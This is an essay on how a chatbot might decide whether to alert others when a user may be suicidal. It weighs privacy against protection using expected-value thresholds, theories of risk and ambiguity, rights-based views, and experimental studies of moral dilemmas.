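# How people weigh privacy, public benefit and mental health under risk, and what their disagreement means for machine ethics

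## The question, the values and the role of probability

Machine ethics is the study of how automated systems should act when their actions affect people. Much of it concerns value trade-offs, which are choices where getting more of one valued thing, such as safety, means giving up some of another, such as privacy. People differ in how much privacy they would give up for public benefit or for someone's mental health, and they also differ when the harm they want to prevent is only probable.

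Someone is talking to a chatbot about sleep, money and a job search, and a few of the messages suggest that they may be thinking about suicide. The system can't be certain. It can keep talking and suggest a crisis line, or it can escalate by passing the conversation to a human reviewer, a relative, a crisis service or the police. Escalating could raise a false alarm, which is an alert about someone who is in no danger and poses none. But if the person is in danger and the system doesn't escalate, the people who could help may never find out.

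OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million users, that is about 1.35 million people a week, the figure in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

One user was Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who had worked as a public health policy analyst. In the fall of 2024 she used a prompt that made ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry. Around early November she told it that she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving, and it urged her to reach out to someone. She also told it that she was not being truthful with her human therapist. In December she told her parents that she was suicidal but assured them they didn't need to worry. She died by suicide in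 February 2025, and her family found the chat logs that July. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, asks in her New York Times essay *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025) whether the chatbot's makers should have programmed it to report the danger to someone who could step in.

Reiley also gives a reason to hesitate. Her daughter may have kept the truth from her therapist because she feared involuntary commitment, and talking to a chatbot had fewer consequences. If she had known that the chatbot would report her, she might have kept the truth from it too.

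### What is at stake

Privacy here means the user's control over who learns what they typed. It covers more than secrecy, since people willingly tell a doctor things they would not want an employer to know. The theory of contextual integrity holds that sharing information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), argued that conversations with AI deserve the kind of protection society gives to conversations with doctors and lawyers, with exceptions for the most critical risks, such as threats to someone's life.

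Societal benefit is the benefit to people other than the one whose interest is at stake, such as fewer infections or a prevented attack. In the suicide case, it goes mostly to family and friends. Rottenberg typed that her death would destroy her family. The distinction between societal benefit and benefit to the user matters because someone may accept an intrusion that protects others but reject the same intrusion when it is only for the user's own good.

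Mental health is harder to place because it is on both sides of the trade-off. The case for alerting is that people at risk need help from other people. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs a human who is trained in risk assessment and can get them into care. A list of tips and a phone number, which is roughly what Rottenberg got, leaves the person at risk to arrange that help, though they are the least able to do so.

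But the response to an alert can cause harm. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, studied involuntary psychiatric hospitalization in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where chance largely determines which physician evaluates a patient. Because some physicians hospitalize more readily than others, the researchers could estimate the effect of hospitalization on patients whom some physicians would have admitted and others released. For these patients, hospitalization raised the probability of death by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a base of 1.1 percent. It also lowered employment and earnings and led more people to end up in shelters, which may help explain the increase.

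These findings are preliminary, come from one county, and don't cover patients whom every physician would admit. Texting a friend is also much less drastic than admitting someone to an inpatient ward, but it could lead to admission. Friends and family made about 49 percent of the referrals in the study, and a frightened relative who gets a vague alert and no transcript may well call for help.

Worry about what a mental health professional will do can also deter people from confiding in one. *When the clinician becomes the manager* cites a study of psychotherapy clients in which 70 percent of those who hid suicidal thoughts feared the practical consequences of telling, mainly involuntary hospitalization. Nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller. Among the young people surveyed in *Non-disclosing youth*, 25.9 percent said they had not told a mental health professional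 partly because they doubted it would stay confidential. A student in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* held back from a university counselor because they were unsure what the counselor would do and what the local reporting laws were.

Fear of consequences only partly explains why people withhold such things from clinicians. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* surveyed two online samples and found that 37 to 38 percent of people who had experienced suicidality had kept it from their clinician. Among people who withheld any of the four threats in the survey (suicidality, depression, abuse and sexual assault), the most common reason was embarrassment, at over 70 percent. So a promise never to alert anyone would lead some people to disclose their distress, but many would still hide it. All of this evidence concerns human clinicians. NDTV's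 *ChatGPT's New 'Duty To Warn'* (2026) raised the same worry about chatbots that can notify a relative, but gave no measurements.

### Expected value and the alert threshold

Probability matters because the system has to act before anyone knows whether the danger is real. The standard approach to such choices is to calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

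Write p for the probability that the person is in danger. Let B be the net good of alerting when the danger is real, compared with staying silent, and let C be the harm of a false alarm. An alert then has a probability p of gaining B and a probability 1 − p of costing C. It beats silence when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Bringing the terms with p together gives p × (B + C) > C, and so

p > C / (B + C)

The right-hand side is the alert threshold, the probability of danger above which a system, or a person, should tell someone else.

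Medicine has long used the same rule to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the classic version, which they credit to Pauker and Kassirer, as 1 / (1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't have the disease. With C in place of H, the two formulas are identical.

Suppose Ruth thinks that alerting about a real danger does 99 times as much good as a false alarm does harm, so B = 99C and her threshold is C/100C, or 1 percent. Daniel puts the ratio at 9 to 1, which gives a threshold of 10 percent. Both look at a conversation and agree that there is a 4 percent chance that the user is in danger. For Ruth, the expected value of an alert is 0.04 × 99C − 0.96 × C, a gain of 3C. For Daniel, it is 0.04 × 9C − 0.96 × C, a loss of 0.6C. Ruth therefore alerts and Daniel doesn't,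 even though they agree about every fact in the conversation and both think that a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the values that a threshold implies. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a doctor who wouldn't do more than 10 biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. That doctor has a threshold of 10 percent and implicitly regards a missed cancer as 9 times worse than a needless biopsy. Likewise, an engineer who sets a chatbot to alert at 2 percent has in effect decided that B is 49 times C. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes this as an opportunity, because building an AI system requires making explicit the values that clinicians often leave unspoken.

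B is the value of what an alert achieves, not the value of a life, so it shrinks if alerts seldom help. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug with a 1 percent risk of a side effect as bad as the heart attack it prevents. If the drug cuts heart attacks by 10 percent, treatment makes sense above a 10 percent risk of heart attack; if it cuts them by 20 percent, the threshold falls to 5 percent. Two people who care equally about life and privacy could still have different thresholds because one has more faith in what a worried parent can do. If alerting makes things worse for people in real danger, as hospitalization seems to have done in the judgment-call cases in Allegheny County, B is negative and no probability is high enough to justify an alert.

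The meaning of "danger" must also stay fixed. If it means that the user will die without help, p is very small and B is very large. If it means that the user is seriously considering suicide, p is larger, but B is smaller because many such people would survive anyway. Either definition works, but mixing them counts the same risk twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn about this error in medical uses of the model.

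Deterrence needs its own term because it affects other users, who read about the policy and stop confiding in the chatbot. If each alert, true or false, does deterrent harm d, the threshold becomes (C + d) / (B + C). When d is four times C, Ruth's threshold rises from 1 percent to 5 percent, and she no longer sends an alert about the conversation at 4 percent. Nobody has a good estimate of d for chatbots, and its value can change the decision for someone with Ruth's weights.

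### Five sources of different verdicts

Ruth and Daniel disagree because they give the values different weights. People can also disagree for four other reasons, and an opinion poll that records only their verdicts will not show why they disagree.

Ruth and Daniel may start from different probabilities. Suicide is rare, which makes it hard to predict even with good data. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies and found that between 6 and 17 percent of the people an algorithm flagged as high risk went on to have the outcome it predicted. They also calculated how a hypothetical algorithm would perform in different populations if its warning multiplied the odds of the outcome by 10. The table applies that multiplier to three of their one-year suicide rates and adds Ruth's and Daniel's verdicts.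 The middle row applies the same arithmetic to their rate for people who have left a psychiatric hospital.

| Population | Suicide rate before the warning | Probability after it | Ruth (1 percent) | Daniel (10 percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 0.01% | 0.1% | silent | silent |
| After discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% | alerts | silent |
| After hospital discharge for self-harm | 2.0% | 17% | alerts | alerts |

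A chatbot usually doesn't know which row its user belongs in. Two reviewers who read the same message and picture different users will reach different probabilities, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. This is ambiguity, uncertainty in which the probabilities themselves are not known precisely. (The figures come mostly from health records and cover a year, whereas an alert concerns the next few hours or days, so they show how base rates work and not what a chatbot's accuracy would be.)

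Ruth and Daniel differ in the weights they assign, as people often do in medicine. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, note that there is often no universally best threshold for a prediction model, because clinicians and patients differ over how bad each kind of error is. Some clinicians worry more about missing a suicide, and others about intervening needlessly. Specialists also disagree about the chatbot case. When OpenAI had clinicians rate whether its models' replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time. The agreement rate doesn't show whether they differed over the risk, the weights or something else.

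Risk attitude is how far someone departs from expected value, for example by giving bad outcomes extra weight. Daniel might accept all his own numbers and still be unwilling to risk a death. If he treats a 4 percent chance of the worst outcome as though it were 12 percent, he alerts, as Ruth does, even though he still thinks a false alarm is just as bad as he did before. Orthodox theory counts this as an error, while risk-weighted theories allow it.

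Situations also differ in their facts, and these differences are easy to mistake for differences in values. In an example from *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat for malaria when it isn't very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy. For a chatbot, the relevant facts include who receives the alert, what that person is likely to do and how old the user is. Altman said that OpenAI would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers, while giving adults more latitude.

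The response that an alert triggers matters most, and it underlies a dispute among suicide researchers. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, partly because they rate as low risk more than half of the people who later die by suicide or go to hospital for self-harm. Seyedsalehi and Fazel had argued the year before that whether a predictive value is too low depends on what it is used for. They cite an economic analysis of American primary care in which a safety plan with follow-up phone calls was cost-effective if at least 0.8 percent of the flagged patients went on to attempt suicide. The threshold for cognitive behavioral therapy, which costs more, was 1.7 percent. Seyedsalehi and Fazel have the stronger argument on this point, since 6 percent is high enough to justify a kind phone call but far too low to justify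 a police visit, though their argument does not address the people whom the algorithm misses.

Finally, some people hold rules that forbid certain trade-offs. Someone who believes that a confidant must never disclose a secret without consent does not need p, B or C to decide, and neither does someone who believes that a threat to life must always be reported. *Responsible Autonomy* (Dignum, 2017) uses the trolley problem to contrast such rules with weighing consequences. In this problem, an observer can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one. If only consequences matter, the observer should divert it. Under a human rights approach, the observer should not, because nobody may decide over the lives of others. Professional codes for therapists combine the two approaches, with a strong duty of confidentiality and a list of dangers that override it.

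Different sources of disagreement call for different remedies. Better data can narrow a disagreement about probabilities or about what alerts do, but it can't show that Daniel's 9 ought to be 99.

### One machine ethics or several

Whether he could learn that from anything is a question in metaethics, the branch of philosophy about what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true. People often confuse several metaethical ideas when they argue about AI.

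Context-dependence is the mildest claim, and almost every moral theory allows for it. The right answer changes with the facts of the situation, though the principles may stay the same. For example, alerting a user's father may be right if he is kind and wrong if he is violent. The same principle, protecting the user, explains both answers.

Moral subjectivism holds that moral truth depends on the attitudes of individuals. On a simple version, "the chatbot should alert" is true for Ruth and false for Daniel, and neither is mistaken if each reports their own attitudes correctly.

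Moral relativism holds that what is right depends on a culture or moral framework, rather than on the individual as in subjectivism. Alerting the family might be right relative to one society's norms and wrong relative to another's. Unlike the subjectivist, the relativist can say that Daniel is wrong if he has misjudged what the relevant framework's norms require.

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If there is a true answer about how much a false alarm matters compared with a missed danger, at least one of Ruth and Daniel is wrong, even if no one can show which. Realism allows the answer to be complex and to depend on circumstances.

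Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values that cannot all be reduced to one. A pluralist can be a realist and think that privacy and survival both really matter. Pluralism poses a problem for the threshold formula, which requires B and C to be measured on a common scale. If no such scale exists, there may be a range of acceptable ratios, or cases where no ratio makes sense.

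A single correct machine ethics would be one set of moral rules or weights that is right for every AI system wherever it is used. The idea has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the weights are fixed, so the weight given to a death, a night of distress or an exposed secret doesn't change between systems or countries. Thresholds could still vary, because a false alarm causes more distress in some places than in others, but the weight of a unit of distress could not. The weak version requires only shared principles, such as protecting life and respecting confidences. How they are applied can vary with the setting, including how much each principle counts when they conflict.

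Dignum cites work by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz which found that cultures hold much the same values but rank them differently. The weak version is compatible with that finding. The strong version implies that some of those rankings are mistaken, which a realist may be willing to accept because, as Dignum also points out, a society can accept what is not morally acceptable.

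## Theories of how much risk is acceptable

Ruth and Daniel disagree about how bad a false alarm is, but both decide by expected value. Decision theorists dispute whether a rational person must do this, and moral philosophers dispute whether anyone should do it when someone else bears the risk.

### Expected value over many decisions

A person who judges options by their expected value is risk-neutral. They regard a 50 percent chance of 100 units of benefit as exactly as good as a guaranteed 50 units, where the units measure how good an outcome is for whoever gets it.

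The usual argument for this attitude is that luck evens out over many decisions. If the conversation with a 4 percent chance of danger happens 1,000 times, about 40 of the users will be in danger, and if the cases are independent, the number will fall between 28 and 52 about 95 percent of the time. By Daniel's weights, where B is 9C, alerting every time does 360C of good and 960C of harm when 40 users are in danger, a net loss of 600C. With 52 users in danger, the net loss is still 480C. So if Daniel alerts at 4 percent out of caution, his policy will almost certainly do more harm than good by his own standards.

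This argument has limits. A chatbot that mistakes song lyrics for a suicide note will do so in every conversation where they come up, so these errors don't average out. The argument also adds up gains and losses across different people, but the family of a user who died doesn't benefit from what the 960 people who had a quiet evening gained.

It also matters whom the chatbot acts for. A chatbot standing in for a counselor who talks to one person faces a single gamble, while one standing in for the company that sets its threshold faces many gambles whose combined outcome is nearly predictable. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. In LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf?* (2021), she argues that the choice between the two perspectives can matter whenever there is risk, even if the individual decisions don't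 affect one another.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak denies that rationality requires risk neutrality. She set out her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, in the book *Risk and Rationality* (2013). For a gamble with a worse outcome L and a better outcome H, where H has probability p,

value = u(L) + r(p) × [u(H) − u(L)]

Here u (utility) measures how good an outcome is. The gambler gets at least u(L) whatever happens, so that part counts in full. The part in brackets is the extra utility the gambler gets only if things go well, and the risk function r gives the weight the gambler puts on it. Buchak requires that r(0) = 0, r(1) = 1 and r never falls as p rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

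Suppose someone must choose between a 50 percent chance of 100 units of benefit, otherwise nothing, and a certain 40 units. The gamble has the higher expected value, at 50 units. A person with r(p) = p² gives the chance of 100 units a weight of only 0.25, so they value the gamble at 25 units and prefer the certain 40. A person with r(p) = √p values the same gamble at about 71 units and prefers it.

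Gambles with more outcomes work the same way, one step at a time. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) compares a dull job worth 4 with a start-up that guarantees 1 and has an 80 percent chance of adding 3, a 30 percent chance of adding a further 2 and a 1 percent chance of adding 1 more. The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, just above the job's 4. Squaring the probabilities lowers the start-up's value to 3.10, and taking their square roots raises it to 4.88.

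According to orthodox theory, people turn down gambles because a second million dollars benefits them less than the first. A problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais shows that this can't be the full explanation. In the first of two choices, people can take $1 million for certain or a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $4 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. In the second, they can take an 11 percent chance of $1 million or a 10 percent chance of $4 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $4 million in the second.

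The two choices cannot both maximize expected utility, whatever utilities the money has. The two problems differ only in an 89 percent chance of an outcome that both options share, which is $1 million in the first problem and nothing in the second. Buchak's formula allows both choices. If r(p) = p² and $4 million has twice the utility of $1 million, the certain $1 million has a value of 1 in the first problem and its alternative 0.99. In the second problem, the chance of $4 million has a value of 0.020 and its alternative 0.012.

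Defenders of expected utility reply that Allais left regret out of his description of the outcomes. They argue that getting nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than just getting nothing, and that expected utility theory fits people's choices once the outcomes include this regret. Buchak answers that her theory isn't expected utility with more complicated outcomes, because a person can feel no regret, care only about what happens to them, and still give more weight to how things go in the worse cases. That seems right, and it describes many people who buy insurance.

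Critics also charge that people with such preferences will accept sure losses or pass up sure gains. For example, a woman with r(p) = p² might own two tickets, one paying 100 if a coin lands heads and the other paying 100 if it lands tails. Taken alone, each ticket is worth 25 to her, so she would sell each for 30 and end up with 60 instead of a certain 100. Buchak argues that no objection of this kind shows that only expected utility maximizers are rational. Outcomes in her theory include everything the person cares about, so the ticket owner should value the tickets together, at 100. The drawback is that the owner can't value one gamble without considering the others she holds.

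Buchak agrees that people who maximize expected utility are rational and denies only that everyone has to do so, as Ahmed explains in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*.

In the alert case, the worst outcome is that the user is in danger and nobody finds out. If a user in danger is worse off, even with help, than a user who suffers a false alarm, an alert is better under Buchak's formula when r(1 − p) is less than B / (B + C). For Daniel, that fraction is 0.9. If he is risk-neutral, his threshold is 10 percent, as before. With r(p) = p², it falls to about 5 percent. With r(p) = p³, it falls to about 3.5 percent, so he would send an alert if the chance of danger were 4 percent.

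But if Daniel instead treats the 1,000 conversations as one gamble over total benefit, he stays silent. The number of users in danger varies so little that cubing in effect raises their share from 4 percent to only about 4.5 percent, far short of the 10 percent he needs. Under Buchak's theory, the answer therefore depends on whether Daniel is judging a conversation or a policy, so Thoma's problem remains.

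### Caution on someone else's behalf

Even if people may choose their own attitude to risk, it doesn't follow that Daniel may apply his to a stranger. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) uses the example of a patient who can lose 2 years of life for certain or take a 10 percent chance of losing 18. The gamble has the smaller expected loss, 1.8 years, but she could sensibly choose either. There are three main views of how a relative or doctor should choose for her: they may use any rational attitude to risk, including their own; they must use one particular attitude, whoever the patient is; or they must defer to hers.

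Philosophers disagree about how much risk we should take on behalf of others. Buchak thinks that we have to defer to the patient's attitude to risk when we know it. Luc Bovens thinks it reasonable to choose more conservatively for others than they would for themselves. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that we should reject risk aversion when other people's welfare is at stake and maximize its expected value.

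Yeo defines three views of moral risk in *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, using the example of a captain who finds 50 people stranded in a storm. The captain can save 45 of them for certain, chosen by lottery, or attempt a rescue with a 90 percent chance of saving all 50 and a 10 percent chance of saving nobody. The expected number of survivors is 45 either way. Moral risk aversion holds that the captain must save the 45, moral risk-seeking that the captain must try to save all 50, and moral risk neutrality that either choice is permissible.

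Risk aversion, risk seeking and risk neutrality each have an argument in their favor. A captain could justify risk aversion by a duty to guard against the worst outcome, in which all 50 die, or by not knowing how much risk the 50 would accept. The argument for risk seeking is based on solidarity, because a captain who tries to save everyone doesn't deliberately leave anyone behind. Yeo notes that this argument may need a decent chance of success, so it could apply at 90 percent and fail at 10. Risk neutrality follows if each life counts equally and the captain maximizes expected value. Neutrality seems the best supported here, because the worst-case argument in effect gives the fiftieth death more weight than the first, and it's hard to see why the fiftieth person should matter more.

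The captain knows which option is cautious, but an engineer told to "err on the side of caution" in the alert case would not. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* distinguishes a wish to avoid the worst states of the world from a wish to avoid actions that do no good or cause harm. These wishes conflict in the alert case. A system designed mainly to avoid an unnoticed death would alert at 4 percent. A system designed mainly to avoid doing harm itself would stay silent, because 96 percent of those alerts would be false alarms.

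Some people would accept a small risk of dying to avoid a large risk that their parents read their secrets, which is one possible reason for a system to defer to the user. But the argument for deference in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* assumes that the decision-maker and the patient agree about how good the outcomes are, and in a suicidal crisis they may not. A system could defer to how cautious the user was last month and still reject the user's judgment tonight that death would be no loss.

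### When nobody knows the probabilities

So far Daniel has known the probability, 4 percent. Often no such number is available, and many people dislike not having one. The economist Daniel Ellsberg imagined one urn with five black and five white balls and another with ten black and white balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever color they have to bet on. This preference is called ambiguity aversion, and it violates expected utility theory. Bradley (2022), in *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity*, gives a medical case where it looks sensible. A doctor prefers a thoroughly tested treatment that works 85 percent of the time to a new one that worked 88 percent of the time in far fewer trials.

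Rowe and Voorhoeve (2018), in *Egalitarianism under severe uncertainty*, make ambiguity aversion part of a theory of justice. They open with an example from 2009, when the British government had to choose whether to spend £1.2 billion on enough drugs and vaccine for everyone, in case the new H1N1 influenza turned out to be severe, or to spend much less. They hold that ambiguity aversion is permissible and that facing unknown odds is a burden that makes a person's prospects worse.

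*The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (Jabarian, 2019) explains the theory through a patient called Ann, whose lifetime well-being is 50 if she goes blind and 80 if a treatment cures her. A treatment with a known 50 percent chance of success gives her an expected well-being of 65. If another treatment's chance of success is known only to lie between 25 and 75 percent, her expected well-being lies between 57.5 and 72.5. The Hurwicz criterion, which Rowe and Voorhoeve use, takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest figures. With 70 percent of the weight on the lowest, the uncertain treatment is worth 62, so her doctor should give up as much as 3 units of her expected well-being to avoid it.

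Jabarian objects that avoiding unknown odds can lead to worse treatment. Suppose that Ann needs two doses and recovers only if two draws from an urn match in color, with the first ball put back before the second draw. With the half-black urn, they match half the time. If a proportion q of the balls in the unknown urn are black, they match with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is never less than one half. A doctor who avoids the unknown urn at each dose therefore ends up with the worse plan. This is a good objection to deciding dose by dose, but it doesn't apply to a doctor who compares whole plans. Even an extremely ambiguity-averse doctor would then favor the unknown urn, because it gives Ann at least a 50 percent chance. Jabarian's other objection is harder to answer. If Ann herself doesn't mind the unknown odds, it's unclear what entitles a planner to be cautious for her.

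Bradley raises the most serious objection. Suppose a ball is drawn from one of two urns, one with known odds and one with unknown odds. Jocelyn wins if the ball is black, and Kit wins if it is white. Either urn produces one winner and one loser, and an impartial observer doesn't care who wins, so the observer considers the urns equally good. But if unknown odds are a burden, both Jocelyn and Kit have better prospects with the known urn, so that urn ought to be better overall.

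Bradley proves that the conflict is general. The proof concerns an observer who is impartial, ranks an option at least as high as another if its outcome is at least as good in every possible state, and respects unanimous advantages when equality isn't at issue. Such an observer can't be averse to ambiguity or allow the Allais choices, so the result also counts against Buchak's theory as a guide to social choice. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel finds a related fault in Buchak's proposal to give extra weight to the worse off, because it can recommend choices that guarantee a worse distribution. Defenders of caution could give up the unanimity condition, arguing that it ignores how individual risks cancel out. Bradley thinks this is more promising than the alternatives but doesn't find a clear reason for it.

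For a chatbot whose type of user is unknown, the probability of danger after a warning might be anywhere from 0.1 to 17 percent, the range in the table above. If Daniel puts 60 percent of the weight on the higher figure, he acts as though the probability were 10.2 percent, which is just enough to justify an alert. But he may know just as little about what the alert will do. If it might bring either a kind phone call or the police, ambiguity aversion also counts against sending it, and the principle includes no rule for which uncertainty should count for more.

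### Rights, prospects and outcomes

All of these theories treat exposing someone to a risk as a drawback to weigh. On a rights-based view, the user has a right not to have their secrets revealed without consent, and a benefit to others doesn't automatically override that right.

Rights are hard to state when outcomes are uncertain. A right that forbids any chance of a violation forbids almost everything, and one that forbids only chances above a cutoff gives strange results near the cutoff. Wei (2026), in *Measure of Morality*, tests a 20 percent cutoff on a variant of the trolley problem. The cutoff allows someone to raise one person's risk of death from 0 to 19 percent in order to raise five people's chance of survival from 10 to 20 percent. But it forbids raising the one person's risk from 19.9 to 20.01 percent, even if this raises the five people's chance of survival from 1 to 99 percent.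 A defender of rights could apply the cutoff to the added risk instead of the total. That fixes this example, but the new cutoff will also give strange results near it.

Still, rights-based views capture a distinction that expected value leaves out, between causing a death and failing to prevent one. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 percent and does nothing for the rest, while the other cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Either way, 80 percent of patients survive, yet doctors systematically favor the treatment that doesn't kill anyone. Likewise, a death that follows a needless alert and a forced hospital stay may weigh more heavily than a death that follows no alert, even if the two are equally likely.

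Contractualists, who hold that rules must be justifiable to each person who lives under them, disagree about when to assess a rule. Ex ante contractualists, such as Aaron James and Johann Frick, judge it by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. By Ruth's weights, an alert at 4 percent risk gives each flagged user an expected gain of 3C, so each has a reason to accept the rule. Ex post contractualists judge the rule by how each person actually fares. Of 1,000 flagged users, 960 can complain that a false alarm left them worse off by C. Without the alerts, the other 40 could complain of losing 99C.

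Under a strict ex post view, we compare these complaints one against one instead of adding them up, so the larger complaint wins however many false alarms there are. It would win even if only one user in a million were in danger, and also with Daniel's 9C. A chatbot that followed this view would have no alert threshold and would alert about almost everyone. That is a strong reason to let either probabilities or the number of people affected count.

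A different difficulty with judging by prospects is deciding whose information to use. A novelist who asks a chatbot for help with a suicide scene knows she is in no danger. On the system's evidence, the expected benefit to her of an alert might outweigh the expected harm, but on her own evidence, it can only harm her.

Prospects also matter for fairness. Beckers and colleagues point out that a policy which harms 1,000 people out of 100,000 seems much worse if the people harmed all come from one poor minority than if the harm falls at random. Two chatbots could send the same number of false alarms, but one might spread them across all users while the other sends nearly all of them about people who mention a psychiatric diagnosis. People with a diagnosis could fairly object to the second chatbot.

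### Coherent and reasonable attitudes

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, distinguishes coherent attitudes to risk from reasonable ones. Someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident may be coherent, but most people would call her unreasonable because she gives too much weight to the worst case. A chatbot that contacted a relative whenever a user sounded sad could be coherent in the same way. Buchak thinks that some attitudes are clearly reasonable and others clearly unreasonable, but that there may be no precise line between them, and her formula doesn't supply one.

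Theory can show Daniel that his verdict on one conversation conflicts with his verdict on a thousand, but not which to give up. In a talk abstract, the Global Priorities Institute's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma similarly objects that expected utility theory implies people are wrong to treat small and large gambles inconsistently, but doesn't identify which of their attitudes they should change. Nor can a test of coherence settle the choice between Ruth's 99 and Daniel's 9, since Ruth and Daniel could each pass it.

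## Experiments that replace certain harm with probable harm

Psychologists have mostly studied moral trade-offs with dilemmas like the trolley problem, in which every outcome is certain. Someone who reads a worrying message can't be certain what will happen. A few research groups have therefore added probabilities to the dilemmas to test whether ordinary people decide by expected value, as Ruth and Daniel do, or treat risk in some other way.

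Participants in these experiments made hypothetical choices about lives, not about privacy or mental health. They were college students or people who take online surveys for small payments. Their answers can't establish what a chatbot's alert threshold should be. The experiments are more useful for identifying which features of a risk change people's verdicts.

### Where the risk ends up

*Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports seven studies with about 3,200 participants. In the largest, with 1,019 people, about half read that Harry could save two people who would otherwise die, but only by raising the risk of death for four bystanders by 25 percentage points. This adds one expected death (0.25 × 4), whatever the starting risk. Participants rated whether Harry should go ahead on a scale from −5 (very confident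 that he should not) to 5 (very confident that he should). The average rating was 1.55 when the risk rose from 0 to 25 percent, 1.19 from 25 to 50, 0.89 from 50 to 75, and −0.55 from 75 to 100.

Someone who maximizes expected value would rate all four plans the same. Ratings actually fell, mostly at the last step, which makes the bystanders' deaths certain. The two middle plans differ by only 0.30, which is small given how widely answers varied within groups of about 130 people. The paper reports that the trend persists without the last step, but it gives the same test statistic for both analyses, so that result is best ignored.

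The final study, with 809 people, is better evidence because none of its harm scenarios involves certainty. Raising ten people's risk from 5 to 50 percent in order to save five scored an average of 0.71, and raising it from 50 to 95 percent scored −0.56.

People seem to care more about the final level of risk than about the size of the increase. In a study of 329 people, plans that left the bystanders with a 50 percent risk received an average rating of 1.27, and plans that left them with a 100 percent risk received −1.18. The size of the increase, 25 or 50 percentage points, made no significant difference. The same was true of the 235 participants who could recall both the starting and the final risk, so inattention doesn't explain the result.

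Participants' judgments departed further from expected value when they compared two plans side by side. When they saw one plan at a time, they supported raising the risk from 95 to 100 percent and opposed raising it from 0 to 95. When they had to choose between the two, they had no significant preference, although the first plan adds 0.2 expected deaths and the second adds 3.8. They also preferred raising a safe group's risk to 85 percent over raising an endangered group's risk from 85 to 100.

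Ryazanov and colleagues regard these side-by-side answers as people's considered judgments. The judgments have some merit, since it may be unfair to increase the risk to people who are already in danger. But fairness would have to matter a great deal to outweigh three lives.

In the final study, other participants read about a plan that would recover a $5,000 investment but raise the risk of losing a $10,000 one. They gave almost the same rating whether that risk rose from 5 to 50 percent or from 50 to 95 percent. If the pattern for lives doesn't hold for money, it may not hold for secrets either.

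### Whether the danger is real

Two years later, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, varied the numbers of people as well as the probabilities. They compared plans by their expected ratio:

expected ratio = (number saved × probability of saving them) / (number killed × probability of killing them)

In the first study, 110 people rated plans to save others from a terrorist attack. The average rating was −2.23 for killing 99 people to save 100, 0.11 for killing one to save two, and 2.20 for killing one to save 100. Further studies found no sign that the net number of lives saved mattered when the ratio of people killed to people saved stayed the same. For example, killing 100 people to save 200 got about the same rating as killing one to save two.

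Ryazanov and colleagues argue that these answers fit threshold deontology, the view that a moral rule forbids harming people, but enough good can override it. People evidently differ over how much good is enough. About 48 percent favored killing one to save two, and 80 percent favored killing one to save 100, so many people have a threshold between those ratios. Ruth and Daniel disagree similarly about false alarms.

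Of all this work, the next two studies are the closest to the alert case. Participants read about Bob, who can destroy a stray missile heading for a house, but only with an explosion that endangers people in a field. In one study, with 616 participants, the missile would certainly hit the house and the explosion had a stated chance of killing the people in the field. In the other, with 603 participants, the explosion would certainly kill the people in the field and the missile had a stated chance of hitting the house. As the probability fell, the number of people at risk rose, so the expected ratio stayed at 1.25, 2 or 5.

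| Stated probability | Average rating when the harm was uncertain | Average rating when the danger was uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.18 | −0.41 |
| 10% | 1.68 | 0.74 |
| 20% | 2.09 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 2.12 | 1.23 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.62 |

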